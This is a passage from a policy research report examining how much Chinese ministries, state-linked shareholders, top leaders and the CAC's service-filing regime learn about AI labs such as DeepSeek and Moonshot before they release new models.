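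| Data Security Law (2021) | Police and state security bodies | Protecting national security or investigating crime | Cooperate when they collect data |
| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Police and state security bodies; the CAC and other regulators for inspections | National security, crime, routine supervision | Give technical support and cooperate with inspections |
| Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | The CAC and other regulators | Inspection of a service offered to the public in China | Explain the training data and the algorithm, and give technical help |
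| Foreign Trade Law | MOFCOM | An investigation that the ministry has announced | Cooperate with questionnaires, hearings and site visits |

These powers are broad enough to cover an unreleased model. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, and a file of weights fits that definition. If state security officers told Moonshot that they needed a copy of K3 to protect national security, the company would have no realistic way to refuse. A large company could easily pay the fine for refusing, which is at most 500,000 yuan (about 70,000 dollars), but a founder would worry far more about what else the authorities could do to the company.

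The strongest powers, however, belong to police and intelligence bodies, while the documented meetings about models involved MOFCOM and the NDRC. A trade official cannot use the National Intelligence Law and would have to persuade another agency to act. MOFCOM's power to investigate begins with a public announcement, so it suits import disputes better than quiet questions about a release. The CAC can ask the most useful technical questions, but the 2023 measures exempt developers that do not offer the model to the Chinese public. Because Moonshot opened its online service for K3 before it published the weights, the measures gave regulators about ten days to ask about that service's training data. If Moonshot had uploaded the weights first, regulators would not have had that time.

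Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials at provincial level or above can summon a company's legal representative only when they find a substantial security risk or when an incident has happened. Either condition is much harder to meet for a model that only its developers have seen than for a product already in use, such as Nvidia's chip.

### What officials are routinely told

None of these laws requires a lab to tell a ministry before it publishes a model. A lab must provide information only when an official asks. Critics who cite the National Intelligence Law are right that Beijing could get almost anything it wanted from a Chinese lab, but we can infer very little from that about what information officials routinely have.

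If ministries do ask, they will probably get a true answer. Suppose a MOFCOM official had called Moonshot in early July and asked when its next model would come out. The company would have had little reason to lie, since it was about to announce the date anyway and might later want the ministry's help with exports. The official would have learned the name, the planned date and perhaps the size of the model, and could have asked for benchmark scores. That would meet the test of advance notice, but the official would still depend on the company's own account of what the model could do.

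There is no public evidence that ministries have learned more than this from meetings, and the part about release dates is itself a guess. No report of a meeting describes a lab handing over model files or letting officials run tests. Because the meetings are private, this is only moderate evidence that neither happened. A lab would not advertise giving weights to a ministry, and people who leak to Reuters may know about the policy discussion but not about technical exchanges. Still, the reports about chips include quantities, product names and the reasons officials asked for. If officials regularly collected release schedules or test results, some of that would probably have leaked too.

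Meetings about possible restrictions also give labs a reason to be less forthcoming. A company that hears in June that the ministry may limit future models has a motive to release its current one before any rule arrives and to say little about the next. A company that hopes to shape the rule has reason to say more, because it needs to explain what it builds and sells. Alibaba and ByteDance, which deal with regulators on many subjects and kept their best models closed, would probably be more inclined to talk. A start-up whose foreign reputation rests on open weights has a stronger incentive to release quickly.

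Regulators could summon Jack Ma three days before Ant's planned listing because Ant, like any company selling shares to the public, had to publish its schedule. A lab about to upload a model has no such schedule to publish. If officials learn of the release an hour afterwards, they can summon the founder but cannot get the weights back.

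## What do state-linked shareholders know about a lab's plans?

Shareholders receive regular reports from a company, without having to call a meeting as a ministry does. At least four of the main independent labs now have public money invested in them, and the amount grew quickly during 2026. These investments could in principle give the state a steady supply of news about coming models, but only if the labs tell shareholders about models as well as finances, and someone passes the news from the investment office to an official who deals with AI.

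### State money in five labs

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) maps the owners of five independent developers as of 6 August. WireScreen sells ownership data on Chinese companies, so it benefits when state money looks hidden, and its figures need checking against a second source wherever one exists. Except for MiniMax, the figures cover only the Chinese operating company. Foreign and venture investors often hold their shares in a parent company abroad that files nothing in China, so a shareholder's percentage of the Chinese company is not its percentage of the whole group.

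One of the five, StepFun, is a Shanghai start-up founded in 2023 by Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president. It also publishes models openly, including Step 3.7 Flash in May 2026, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

| Lab | State-linked money | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A national AI fund with 0.28% in August; state-linked investors supplied about 27% of the second 2026 round | The founder, Liang Wenfeng |
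| Moonshot | 18 government bodies with 18.1% of the Beijing company, all through funds | The founder, Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% |
| Z.ai | Government bodies with 4.9% of the listed company, Tsinghua University with 3.5% | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% |
| MiniMax | No figure from WireScreen; the largest outside holder is Alibaba, with 12.6% | The founder, Yan Junjie, through shares with extra votes |
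| StepFun | Shanghai state vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital; percentages not yet available | Unclear until the new share register appears |

The Z.ai figures are the most reliable, because they come from the company's listing prospectus. The figure for MiniMax is missing, but a government body may still own shares in it. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main investment company, joined a StepFun funding round in December 2024. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that the Hong Kong government's investment company invested in StepFun in May 2026.

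### Following the money from Moonshot to the pension fund

WireScreen found thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company, none of them a government body. It traced each shareholder back to its owners and multiplied the ownership percentages at each step. For example, if a fund owns 11.8 percent of the company and a city finance bureau supplied a tenth of the fund's capital, the bureau has a look-through holding of 1.18 percent, even if it has never dealt with Moonshot. WireScreen added up eighteen such holdings to get 18.1 percent.

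The largest state-linked stake, 7.4 percent, belongs to the National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages the national pension reserve. The body that owns the big central state companies on the government's behalf has 1.3 percent. Together these two central bodies hold 8.7 percent, a little under half of the state-linked total. Local governments hold the rest, from Shenzhen (2.7 percent) and Yangzhou (1 percent) down to a district asset office with 0.1 percent.

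In early July, company records on the Tianyancha service listed two new direct shareholders in Moonshot: a technology innovation fund that carries the pension reserve's name, and a growth fund from Shenzhen. They are very probably the "technology-innovation fund" (4.0 percent) and the "growth fund" (11.8 percent) on WireScreen's chart, which leaves out their names. If so, at most 4.0 points of the pension reserve's 7.4 percent come through the innovation fund, and the rest must come through other shareholders. WireScreen is right that the register lists no government body, but it exaggerates in saying that a reader of the register would take Moonshot for a purely private company, because one shareholder has the pension reserve's name in its title. China Daily had also reported the state money in May. *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) named the Beijing AI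 Industry Investment Fund, the telecoms operator China Mobile and a fund under Shanghai's Guosheng Group.

Only WireScreen has published the 18.1 percent total, and the figure can quickly go out of date. Moonshot's registered capital rose from 1 million yuan at the start of 2026 to about 11.58 million on 22 September, according to 界面新闻's *月之暗面增资至约1158万元，增幅约417%* (2026). The September increase could be a bookkeeping step before a listing, with every shareholder's percentage unchanged, or it could have brought in new owners.

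Suppose Moonshot has finished a model and plans to publish it in two weeks. The news could reach Beijing through the pension reserve only by the following route.

1. Moonshot tells the manager of the innovation fund. This is quite likely if the manager talks to the company often, since the launch affects the value of the fund's stake.
2. The manager tells the pension reserve. The reserve is a limited partner, meaning that it supplies money and leaves the investment decisions to the manager. It normally receives periodic reports on the fund's accounts and on the value of what the fund owns. A release two weeks away would fall between two reports, and a manager would have little reason to phone about it.
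3. The pension reserve tells the Ministry of Finance, which supervises it. The ministry wants to know whether the reserve is earning enough to help pay future pensions.
4. The Ministry of Finance tells the CAC or MOFCOM. It has no routine reason to do so.

The district office is even worse placed to know the lab's plans. Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* put the company's value at about 50 billion dollars. If the office's 0.1 percent stake applied to the whole group, it would be worth about 50 million dollars. The office would care about the value of that stake, but it would have no use for a model's release date.

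A state fund is most likely to hear about an unreleased model before it invests, because buyers ask about a company's plans and a company raising money likes to describe its next product. State-backed funds were joining Moonshot's rounds in May, and the two funds above appeared on the register by 9 July, eight days before the K3 launch. Their managers could well have heard about K3 weeks before the public did, though they were professional investors who had probably promised to keep such information confidential and who wanted K3 to come out.

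### DeepSeek took the money and kept the votes

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026, its first outside funding. Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* relayed the terms from The Information, an American technology news site, but could not verify them. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the central government uses to back the industry, invested about 980 million yuan directly in the company, with votes and no ban on selling. All other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. Sun (2026) adds that these investors receive financial information and priority to invest in later rounds.

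The second round was twice as large as the June round and brought in far more state money. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed a total of 105.5 billion yuan, with about 27 percent from state investors, up from 2 percent in June. Two percent of the June round is about 1 billion yuan, roughly what the national fund invested, so that fund was probably the only state investor at the time.

DeepSeek has not confirmed these sums (刘 2026, *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*), but they can be tested against the company registry. In November a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, with 31 outside investors, became a shareholder. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨 2026) lists each investor's share. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, a state-owned investment bank, have 7.65 percent each, a fund linked to China Life has 4.78 percent and China Telecom has 2.87 percent. Two vehicles of the state-backed bank CICC and a fund linked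 to the chipmaker SMIC bring the state-linked total to about 26 percent, close to the press figure.

Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership, holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁* (郑, 2026). China Mobile's share of the partnership amounts to about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek, and the state-linked investors together have between 4 and 5 percent. None of them can vote, because a company 99 percent owned by Liang manages the partnership. The national fund's directly held stake will have shrunk to about 0.23 percent if it bought nothing more. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* calculates that Liang's economic interest fell from about 82 percent to 67.42 percent, but he controls nearly all the votes.

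The investors did not learn much either. People close to the deal told 杨 that participants received little material about DeepSeek. Investors who asked for better terms through their fund managers were mostly told there was nothing to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted the names the fund managers submitted and turned down at least one. One state-owned investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure. These anonymous accounts come from both successful and disappointed buyers, but they match the terms on the register.

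Liang told investors in September that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Investors need that kind of figure, but it contains no information about the next model.

### What a small shareholder may see

DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company. Under China's revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, any shareholder in such a company, however small its stake, may copy the charter, the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports. A shareholder may also ask in writing to inspect the accounting books, but the company can refuse if it has good grounds to suspect an improper purpose.

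The national AI fund has better legal rights than China Mobile, even though the fund has perhaps 0.23 percent of DeepSeek and China Mobile has 1.3 percent. China Mobile is a partner in Hangzhou Chengyan and is not itself a shareholder in DeepSeek. It can ask to see the partnership's accounts, but Liang's management company exercises the partnership's rights against DeepSeek.

Moonshot became a joint-stock company, the type that can sell shares to the public, on 29 July, according to its registry entry. Shareholders in a joint-stock company can still read resolutions and reports and ask questions about the business. But to inspect the books, they must have held at least 3 percent of the shares for 180 days in a row, unless the charter sets a lower threshold. A fund that joined in early July with 4 percent would qualify in early January 2027. DeepSeek will have to make the same change before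 it lists, and the national fund will then fall below the threshold.

None of these documents would normally reveal a planned release. A shareholder would be most likely to find the date in a board resolution, if the board had voted on it. Under the law, the board decides on business plans and managers run daily operations, so a launch is usually a matter for managers. Changes to the charter or the capital, mergers, and winding up the company need a two-thirds majority of votes. The eighteen government bodies behind Moonshot could not block these even if they voted together, and their fund managers cast the votes anyway.

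Investors can get more by contract. Venture investors commonly ask for monthly or quarterly accounts, the annual budget, a board seat or a non-voting observer, and the right to veto certain steps, usually issuing new shares, selling the company, taking on large debts and changing the main line of business. The labs' contracts with their private investors are not public, so outsiders cannot rule out an unusual clause about products. Investors normally do not want one, though, because they would have to approve every update.

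Many contracts require investors' consent before a company sells or licenses its core technology outside the ordinary course of business. This clause might cover a model release, even if it wasn't written for that purpose, because a lab that publishes weights under an open licence is licensing its core technology to everyone. An investor in a lab that had always kept its models closed could argue that the release needed consent. The argument would fail at DeepSeek or Moonshot, because publishing weights is part of their ordinary business and their investors knew that when they invested.

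A state-linked shareholder would learn the most through a board or observer seat, because directors hear about the schedule and can ask what the model does. Moonshot's July filing added one director, Zhang Yutong, a company executive. The filing covers only additions, so a state fund may already have had a seat, though no public report describes one.

Bloomberg relayed a report that regulators had opened a data-security investigation in the autumn into DeepSeek and Moonshot, in which state investors already owned shares. This also suggests that regulators learned little from the shareholdings, since they evidently needed their own powers to find out how the companies handled user data. It is weak evidence about releases, though, because an investor rarely sees how a company handles user data.

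### After a Hong Kong listing

Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January. Hong Kong law requires listed companies to publish inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. Inside information is specific information about the company that investors do not generally know and that would probably move the share price materially if they did. News of a strong new model could easily meet that definition for a company whose business is models.

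Z.ai may withhold such news while a plan is incomplete, or if the news is a trade secret, as long as it takes reasonable precautions and the news stays confidential. So it can prepare a release in private and confidentially tell people who need to know, such as a lawyer or a bank. It can't casually brief one favoured shareholder, because a leak would end the protection and force a public announcement.

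Trading on advance news of a model release is insider dealing, which carries up to ten years in prison in Hong Kong. A city investment fund that learned of a coming GLM model would have to stop trading Z.ai shares until the launch, so most funds would prefer not to be told. The stock exchange also expects early investors to give up most special rights when a company lists, including vetoes and the right to name directors. They can keep a special right to information only if the public gets the same information at the same time. Any government body with a contractual right to information about Z.ai before the public should therefore have lost that right when the company listed in January.

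Shareholders other than Yan have even less influence at MiniMax. His holding entities had 72.1 percent of the votes when the company listed, and in July they still controlled it with 22.7 percent of the shares.

Moonshot has filed confidentially for Hong Kong and plans to list in the first quarter of 2027, so the same rules will probably reach it soon. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, and a central body could learn more from that listing than from all the shareholdings. A STAR Market prospectus has to describe the stage, budget and aims of the company's research projects. The exchange reviews the draft and sends questions, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission decides on the registration. For a few months, officials could ask DeepSeek in writing about the models it is developing and expect an answer. CITIC Securities, which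 is preparing the listing, would see even more. But the officials would be checking whether the company had told investors the truth, and would have no reason to test whether a model was dangerous. After the listing, DeepSeek would disclose only what the stock-market rules require.

### Special management shares

The state also holds special management shares, or golden shares, to gain influence, with little regard for profit. Each is usually a stake of about one percent in a subsidiary that holds content licences, and it comes with a board seat.

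ByteDance is the best-known case. In April 2021 a company owned by the CAC's investment fund, the state broadcaster and a Beijing city investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and named one of its three directors, Wu Shugang, who had worked at the CAC. ByteDance has said that the arrangement exists because of Chinese news licensing rules and does not affect its business abroad. In January 2023 the CAC's fund took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou, which press reports linked to the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb.

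The clearest published terms of a state shareholding are in the annual report to American investors from Weibo, the microblogging company. A state investor with 1 percent of a Weibo subsidiary appoints one of the subsidiary's three directors, and that director can veto certain decisions about content and certain future financings. What users can read and who can invest are traditional concerns of the CAC.

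ByteDance runs its Doubao chatbot through a different subsidiary from the one with the state-linked shareholder, and Alibaba's Qwen team works outside the Guangzhou company. A director who decides on news items at one subsidiary has no formal say over a model at another, though he presumably knows whom to contact there.

No public record shows that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or StepFun has issued a special management share. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek resembles one because it is tiny, held directly and the only outside holding with votes. However, reports of the deal mention no board seat or veto, and without those, 0.28 percent of the votes does not let the fund decide anything. The fund may simply have insisted on owning shares in its own name, like the state-owned investor that stayed out of the second round.

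A golden share in a lab could give the state a director with a veto over publishing weights. That director would hear about each release beforehand, and could demand test results from the managers and block the release. This would be closer to a pre-release review than any other ownership arrangement, and the state has already written a similar clause at Weibo. The CAC could ask for a golden share as a condition of something the lab wants. It apparently has not done so, which suggests that controlling open weights was not a priority when these companies were raising money, or that officials expected the labs to comply without one.

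### How fund managers see government investors

A fund manager nearly always stands between a government body and a lab. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2024) reports a field experiment on what fund managers think of government money, run with the leading service provider in China's venture capital and private equity market. The participants were fund managers and the investors who supply their capital, and together they accounted for nearly $1 trillion in assets. They rated profiles of possible partners in which the researchers had randomly varied features such as government ties. Participants knew the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because the organisers would use the ratings to match them with real partners.

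The average private fund manager disliked investors with government ties. The best-performing managers disliked them most, while managers of government-owned firms did not mind them. In follow-up questions, managers mainly cited political interference in decisions. Because the study assigned the ties at random, other differences between investors, such as their size or how quickly they pay, can't explain the result. The study measured managers' preferences, so it doesn't show how much interference takes place.

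The experiment predates the AI boom and included no AI labs. Still, a manager who expects interference has a motive to send a government investor its reports on time and volunteer nothing else, which makes a leak of release plans along the Moonshot chain less likely. DeepSeek's conduct also fits the finding about top performers. It had more willing investors than it had room for, so it could take state money and refuse the interference that normally comes with it, which weaker labs are less able to do.

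StepFun's suspended listing shows why a founder might worry about having state-linked shareholders. On 24 November 2026 the Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation into Chen Jining, the Party chief of Shanghai, who had made AI central to the city's economic plans. StepFun, which Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment had backed, soon suspended its plan to list in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. The securities regulator was reviewing investments linked to Chen. Reuters had not established wrongdoing by any of the companies.

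The same affair suggests that officials also learn about labs through personal contact, which share registers don't record. The city's investment company managed 41 funds worth more than 300 billion yuan in August, too many for its staff to follow each lab's release plans. But the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao relayed a claim by a person familiar with the matter that almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support, for introductions to investors or a chance to show its technology at industry events. Chen also sat on the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen leaders, so anything a founder told him about a coming model reached a member of the central leadership without going through a fund report.

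## What passes when a founder meets Xi Jinping or the premier?

A few founders have met Premier Li Qiang or Xi Jinping directly, without going through lower officials. Either leader could stop a model's release with a phone call, regardless of the law. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended two such meetings, four weeks apart, in early 2025. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on the day of the first, so the two meetings are a good test of whether leaders learn about models this way.

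### Li Qiang's symposium on 20 January 2025

Early each year the premier collects comments on the draft government work report, the policy statement he delivers to the national legislature in March. On the afternoon of Monday 20 January 2025, Li chaired a session for this purpose with people from business, education, science, culture, health and sport. *DeepSeek founder becomes a guest*, a Geopolitechs newsletter post, includes a translation of the state broadcaster's readout (the official summary of a meeting), which lists nine speakers. They were executives from two state-owned banks, the Party secretary of Zhejiang University, two robotics experts, a deputy director of the National Library, a deputy director of a leading Beijing hospital, a world champion gymnast and Liang. Liang was the only speaker from a company that builds large language models. Wu Zhenglong, the secretary-general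 of the State Council (China's cabinet), also attended.

The session took place behind closed doors, according to Business Recorder's *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, and the government did not publish the speeches. The English readout, Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), does not name any speaker, company or product. According to Xinhua, the guests called the past year's achievements hard-won and offered suggestions, which it did not describe. Li asked them to make more policy recommendations and to report actively on social conditions and public opinion, which is the closest the published record comes to a request for information.

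State television showed Liang speaking, and the People's Daily reported the meeting on its front page the next day. Yam and Ha concluded that the invitation put DeepSeek at the center of the government's plan for a technology-driven economic recovery. The invitation is weak evidence for that, because Liang was one of nine participants, who included a gymnast and a librarian.

Nine speakers and the premier all spoke in one afternoon, so Liang probably had about ten minutes. He was there to comment on a document about the whole economy. He could have mentioned his next model, but a detailed account of its capabilities would have been out of place.

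### R1 came out the same day

DeepSeek's own announcements give the dates:

- **20 November 2024.** DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online as a chat service. In the announcement, DeepSeek (2024) claimed results level with OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised "Open-source models & API coming soon!"
- **26 December 2024.** It released V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. The date comes from the release list that DeepSeek (2024) keeps for developers.
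- **20 January 2025.** It released R1 itself. DeepSeek (2025) published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, together with six smaller models derived from R1.

The order of events on 20 January is less certain. Geopolitechs writes that DeepSeek released R1 around noon and that Liang then left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in central Beijing. The newsletter gives no source for the hour, and DeepSeek's announcement gives only the date. If the account is right, Liang could not have given the premier advance notice of the release at the meeting. If R1 came out that evening, the premier could have had a few hours' warning, too little time to examine the model but enough to tell Liang to wait.

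An official who followed AI closely did not need the meeting to learn about R1. Anyone who read DeepSeek's November announcement knew two months ahead that the company intended to publish a reasoning model and roughly how good it would be at mathematics, though not the exact release date. So if somebody in Beijing knew that R1 was coming, this would not show that DeepSeek had told the government anything in private.

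### Did officials know the firm or the model?

Liang's invitation must have gone out before 20 January, so the public release of R1 cannot explain it. The officials who drew up the list evidently knew the firm already. DeepSeek's V2 model had started a price war among Chinese AI companies in 2024, and V3 had come out 25 days before the meeting. Zhejiang connections may have helped too. Liang studied at Zhejiang University, whose Party secretary spoke at the same session, and Li Qiang was once governor of the province.

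There is much less evidence that they knew about R1. The best clue is *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), which the government of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, put online two days after the meeting. It praises Liang for models said to rival GPT-4, which was then almost two years old, and for V2's low running costs, but it does not mention V3 or R1. Hangzhou had good reason to publicize a model that a local company had just released and that matched OpenAI's o1, so the omission suggests that the people writing about Liang for the government were working from a profile several months old. This is weak evidence, though, because a web editor in Hangzhou may have known less than the premier's staff in Beijing.

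Observers disagree about how well the state knew DeepSeek before the meeting with Li Qiang. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* says the company had "flown under the radar domestically" until then, when policymakers at the highest level officially took notice. The Jamestown Foundation sees DeepSeek's backer High-Flyer as part of a network of state and corporate institutions that already trusted it. Both can be right, because officials who grant tax status or draft data standards can know a company well even if the premier has never heard of it.

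The invitation is good evidence that someone on the premier's staff knew about the firm. We can infer almost nothing from it about whether they knew about the model, because V2 and V3 were enough to get Liang invited.

### Xi's symposium on 17 February 2025

R1 was already known worldwide when Liang met Xi. On 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value as investors worried that cheap Chinese models would reduce demand for its chips.

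The symposium on the morning of 17 February was about the private economy in general. Wang Huning, who ranks fourth in the Party leadership, presided, and Xi spoke after hearing from the guests. Li Qiang and the senior vice-premier Ding Xuexiang also attended. Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders* includes a translation of the full Xinhua readout, which names six speakers:

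- Ren Zhengfei of Huawei
- Wang Chuanfu of the carmaker BYD
- Liu Yonghao of the farming group New Hope
- Yu Renrong of the chip company Will Semiconductor
- Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree
- Lei Jun of Xiaomi

Liang is not among them and appears only in the television footage, seated in the front row with Jack Ma of Alibaba and Pony Ma of Tencent. *Who are the tech giants attending symposium with President Xi?* (Guo, 2025), an article for the state broadcaster's English channel, also distinguishes those who spoke from those who were only shown on camera. The organisers invited 31 entrepreneurs, according to RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, which reads Liang's presence as a sign that the leadership has put AI at the core of its national strategy.

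The government published more this time, but nothing about models. Xinhua's short midday notice, *Xi attends symposium on private enterprises, delivers speech* (2025), named only the leaders. In the long readout, Xi promised to help private firms with expensive loans and unpaid bills, and told officials to stop excessive fees, fines and inspections. The readout mentions technological innovation in general terms, but not AI. The meeting was meant to reassure business owners after years of crackdowns. Jack Ma's presence, more than four years after the authorities halted Ant Group's share sale, did more to reassure them than anything Liang could have said.

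Guests who speak at these meetings can end up in a discussion with Xi. At a similar symposium in November 2018, he frequently interrupted the ten entrepreneurs who spoke and discussed their points with them, according to the official account that Geopolitechs summarises. A speaker in February 2025 might have been asked about future products. Liang, who was in the audience, would have needed a private conversation with an official before or after the session to discuss his, and readouts don't record those conversations.

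Guo's article also shows how loosely state media followed the technology. The profile, written for the occasion four weeks after R1 came out, calls DeepSeek a company specialising in "AI-driven data analysis and search technologies" and its new model "DeepSeek-1". A broadcaster's reporter doesn't brief Xi, but the profile suggests that people could know of DeepSeek without knowing much about its technology.

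### How surprised were the leaders?

A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes China's leaders as "Seemingly surprised by their developers' success", but cites no source for that remark. It then describes how the leaders responded: they invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings, encouraged local governments to use AI and promised better laws. Its source for the meetings is a New York Times report on the February symposium. The judgement that the leaders were surprised therefore rests on how they behaved after R1, so "seemingly" is an appropriate hedge.

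Carnegie reports better evidence elsewhere that R1's success caught officials off guard, though it presents this evidence as a sign of tighter control. After R1, the authorities in Zhejiang reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. If officials had understood in December what DeepSeek was about to publish, they would probably have imposed at least some of these measures then.

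The January invitation is consistent with this. The people who invited Liang thought he was worth hearing on the economy, and they gave him the same standing as a robotics professor or a hospital director. As far as the public record shows, nobody treated his staff as holders of state secrets at that point.

But Beijing could have known that R1 was coming and still been surprised by its success. Investors had R1's weights, technical report and benchmark scores for a week before they panicked, and V3's for a month. Officials with the same information two weeks earlier might have been just as surprised. Carnegie's judgement, if it is right, makes it unlikely that anyone in government had examined the model and understood what it would do to the company's reputation abroad, but it does not settle whether Beijing had advance notice of R1.

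### Later meetings with AI founders

On 19 January 2026, a year after Liang, Yan Junjie of MiniMax was one of nine speakers at Li Qiang's symposium. The topics were that year's work report and the draft of the next five-year plan, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to solicit opinions on draft gov't work report* (2026). Zhang notes in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Yan was the second representative of an AI company to attend this event, after Liang. By that count, the founders of Moonshot and Z.ai had not yet attended. They may have met leaders elsewhere, since readouts name only some of the people present and nobody publishes a list of private meetings. Jack Ma represented Alibaba in February 2025, but he had given up his posts there years earlier and was a poor source on Qwen's plans.

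Yan had a strong reason to avoid talking about unreleased models, because MiniMax was by then subject to Hong Kong's rules on inside information and the chief economist of CITIC Securities was one of the other speakers. Yu Xiaohui was probably the guest best able to ask Yan a technical question. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that tests AI products, and could contact MiniMax at any time without the premier's help.

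Founders can apparently also stay away, at least from lower-ranking hosts. On 13 February 2025 the Party secretary of Zhejiang, Wang Hao, held a technology symposium with local companies including Alibaba Cloud and Unitree, but DeepSeek was absent. The consultancy Trivium China finds it hard to imagine that the province had not invited its most famous start-up, and guesses that DeepSeek declined (*Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?*, 2025). Liang may instead have been busy. Four days later he was in Beijing for Xi's meeting.

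These meetings are also far too rare to cover every release. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) describes the February symposium as the first of its kind since 2018. Xi did meet business leaders in July 2020, but that group included foreign investors and managers of state-owned firms. The premier's symposium takes place every year and has included one AI founder at a time. Of the four new or updated models DeepSeek announced in the two months up to and including 20 January 2025, only R1 coincided with a meeting.

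### What the briefing papers might contain

Before a premier meets nine guests, officials have to propose names, check backgrounds and write something about each person. Speakers at events like this also commonly submit their remarks in advance. These documents could contain much more information than the meeting itself, and they would reach staff who have time to follow up.

The government has not published the briefing papers for either symposium, and little is known about them. According to the readouts, the draft work report went out to departments and regions for comment, and officials invited the guests to respond to it. Wu Zhenglong, who attended both meetings, is in charge of the State Council's General Office, which handles the premier's papers and schedule. That makes his office the most likely place for a note on DeepSeek, but nobody outside has seen one.

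A note on Liang from early January could quite plausibly have mentioned R1. DeepSeek had already promised the model in public, it was nearly finished, and a company that wants to impress the premier's staff will describe its newest work. If the note did mention R1, a central body had advance notice of the model, perhaps with a date. The staff may not have done anything with it, because their job was to collect suggestions for the work report, and they would have wanted to know what Liang thought the government should do about chips, talent or computing power. In the report he delivered that March, Li called for the wide use of large models and the development of intelligent robots, which is the kind of result the meeting was meant to produce. There is no sign that anyone's remarks led to a check on a model.

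The briefing papers for Xi's symposium were probably even less technical. The organisers needed profiles of 31 business owners, and the heads of the United Front Work Department and the Publicity Department, who attended, would care about a founder's loyalty and public image. A profile of Liang would certainly have described R1, but anyone could already download the model.

The difference between the meeting and the papers would matter most if a founder's next model were dangerous and not yet public. A line in a briefing note could then give the General Office a few weeks to alert the CAC or MOFCOM. But the staff would first have to recognise the danger from the founder's description.

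## What does the filing of AI services tell the regulator before launch?

An AI company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China must first file a written account of it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A published regulation requires this service filing from private and state-owned firms alike, so the CAC doesn't have to rely on a founder's willingness to talk. It therefore learns about many AI products before their users do. But the requirement covers services offered to people in China, and a lab can publish a model's weights without offering a service.

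### Who has to file

The CAC set up a mandatory register for recommendation algorithms in 2022 and adapted it after ChatGPT appeared, according to the Carnegie Endowment history. In April 2023, its first draft rules for generative AI required companies to ensure "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and output, a standard no developer could have met. Chinese scholars proposed softer wording, and Baidu quietly lobbied for changes. The CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies issued the final version that July as interim measures, which took effect in August 2023 and are still in force.

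The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. They exempt developers that don't serve that public, such as a bank with an internal assistant, a university with a research model or a company that sells its service only to foreign customers.

Among the services covered by the rules, those that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file. A general chatbot clearly qualifies. An app that calls a model somebody else has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. It is hard to tell from outside which procedure applies. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant that draws on a ByteDance model but still went through the full national procedure.

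### From the application to the filing number

A company with a new chatbot goes through roughly these steps.

1. It files its algorithm with the central CAC. Lawyers at Fangda Partners call the combination of this step and the service filing a "dual filing" (Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain the difference).
2. It tests its own service against a national standard and writes a safety self-assessment.
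3. It sends the provincial cyberspace office an application form with the self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its set of test questions. The form asks where the training data came from and how much there was.
4. Officials at the provincial office read the documents and put their own questions to the service through test access.
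5. If they are satisfied, they recommend the service to the central level. In the Mercedes case, several national authorities reviewed it, including the CAC.
6. The CAC adds the service to its public list with a filing number. The company has to display the number and the model's name in the product.

Officials can see how the service answers questions, as a user would, but the filing package does not include the model's weights, so they cannot examine its internals or retrain it.

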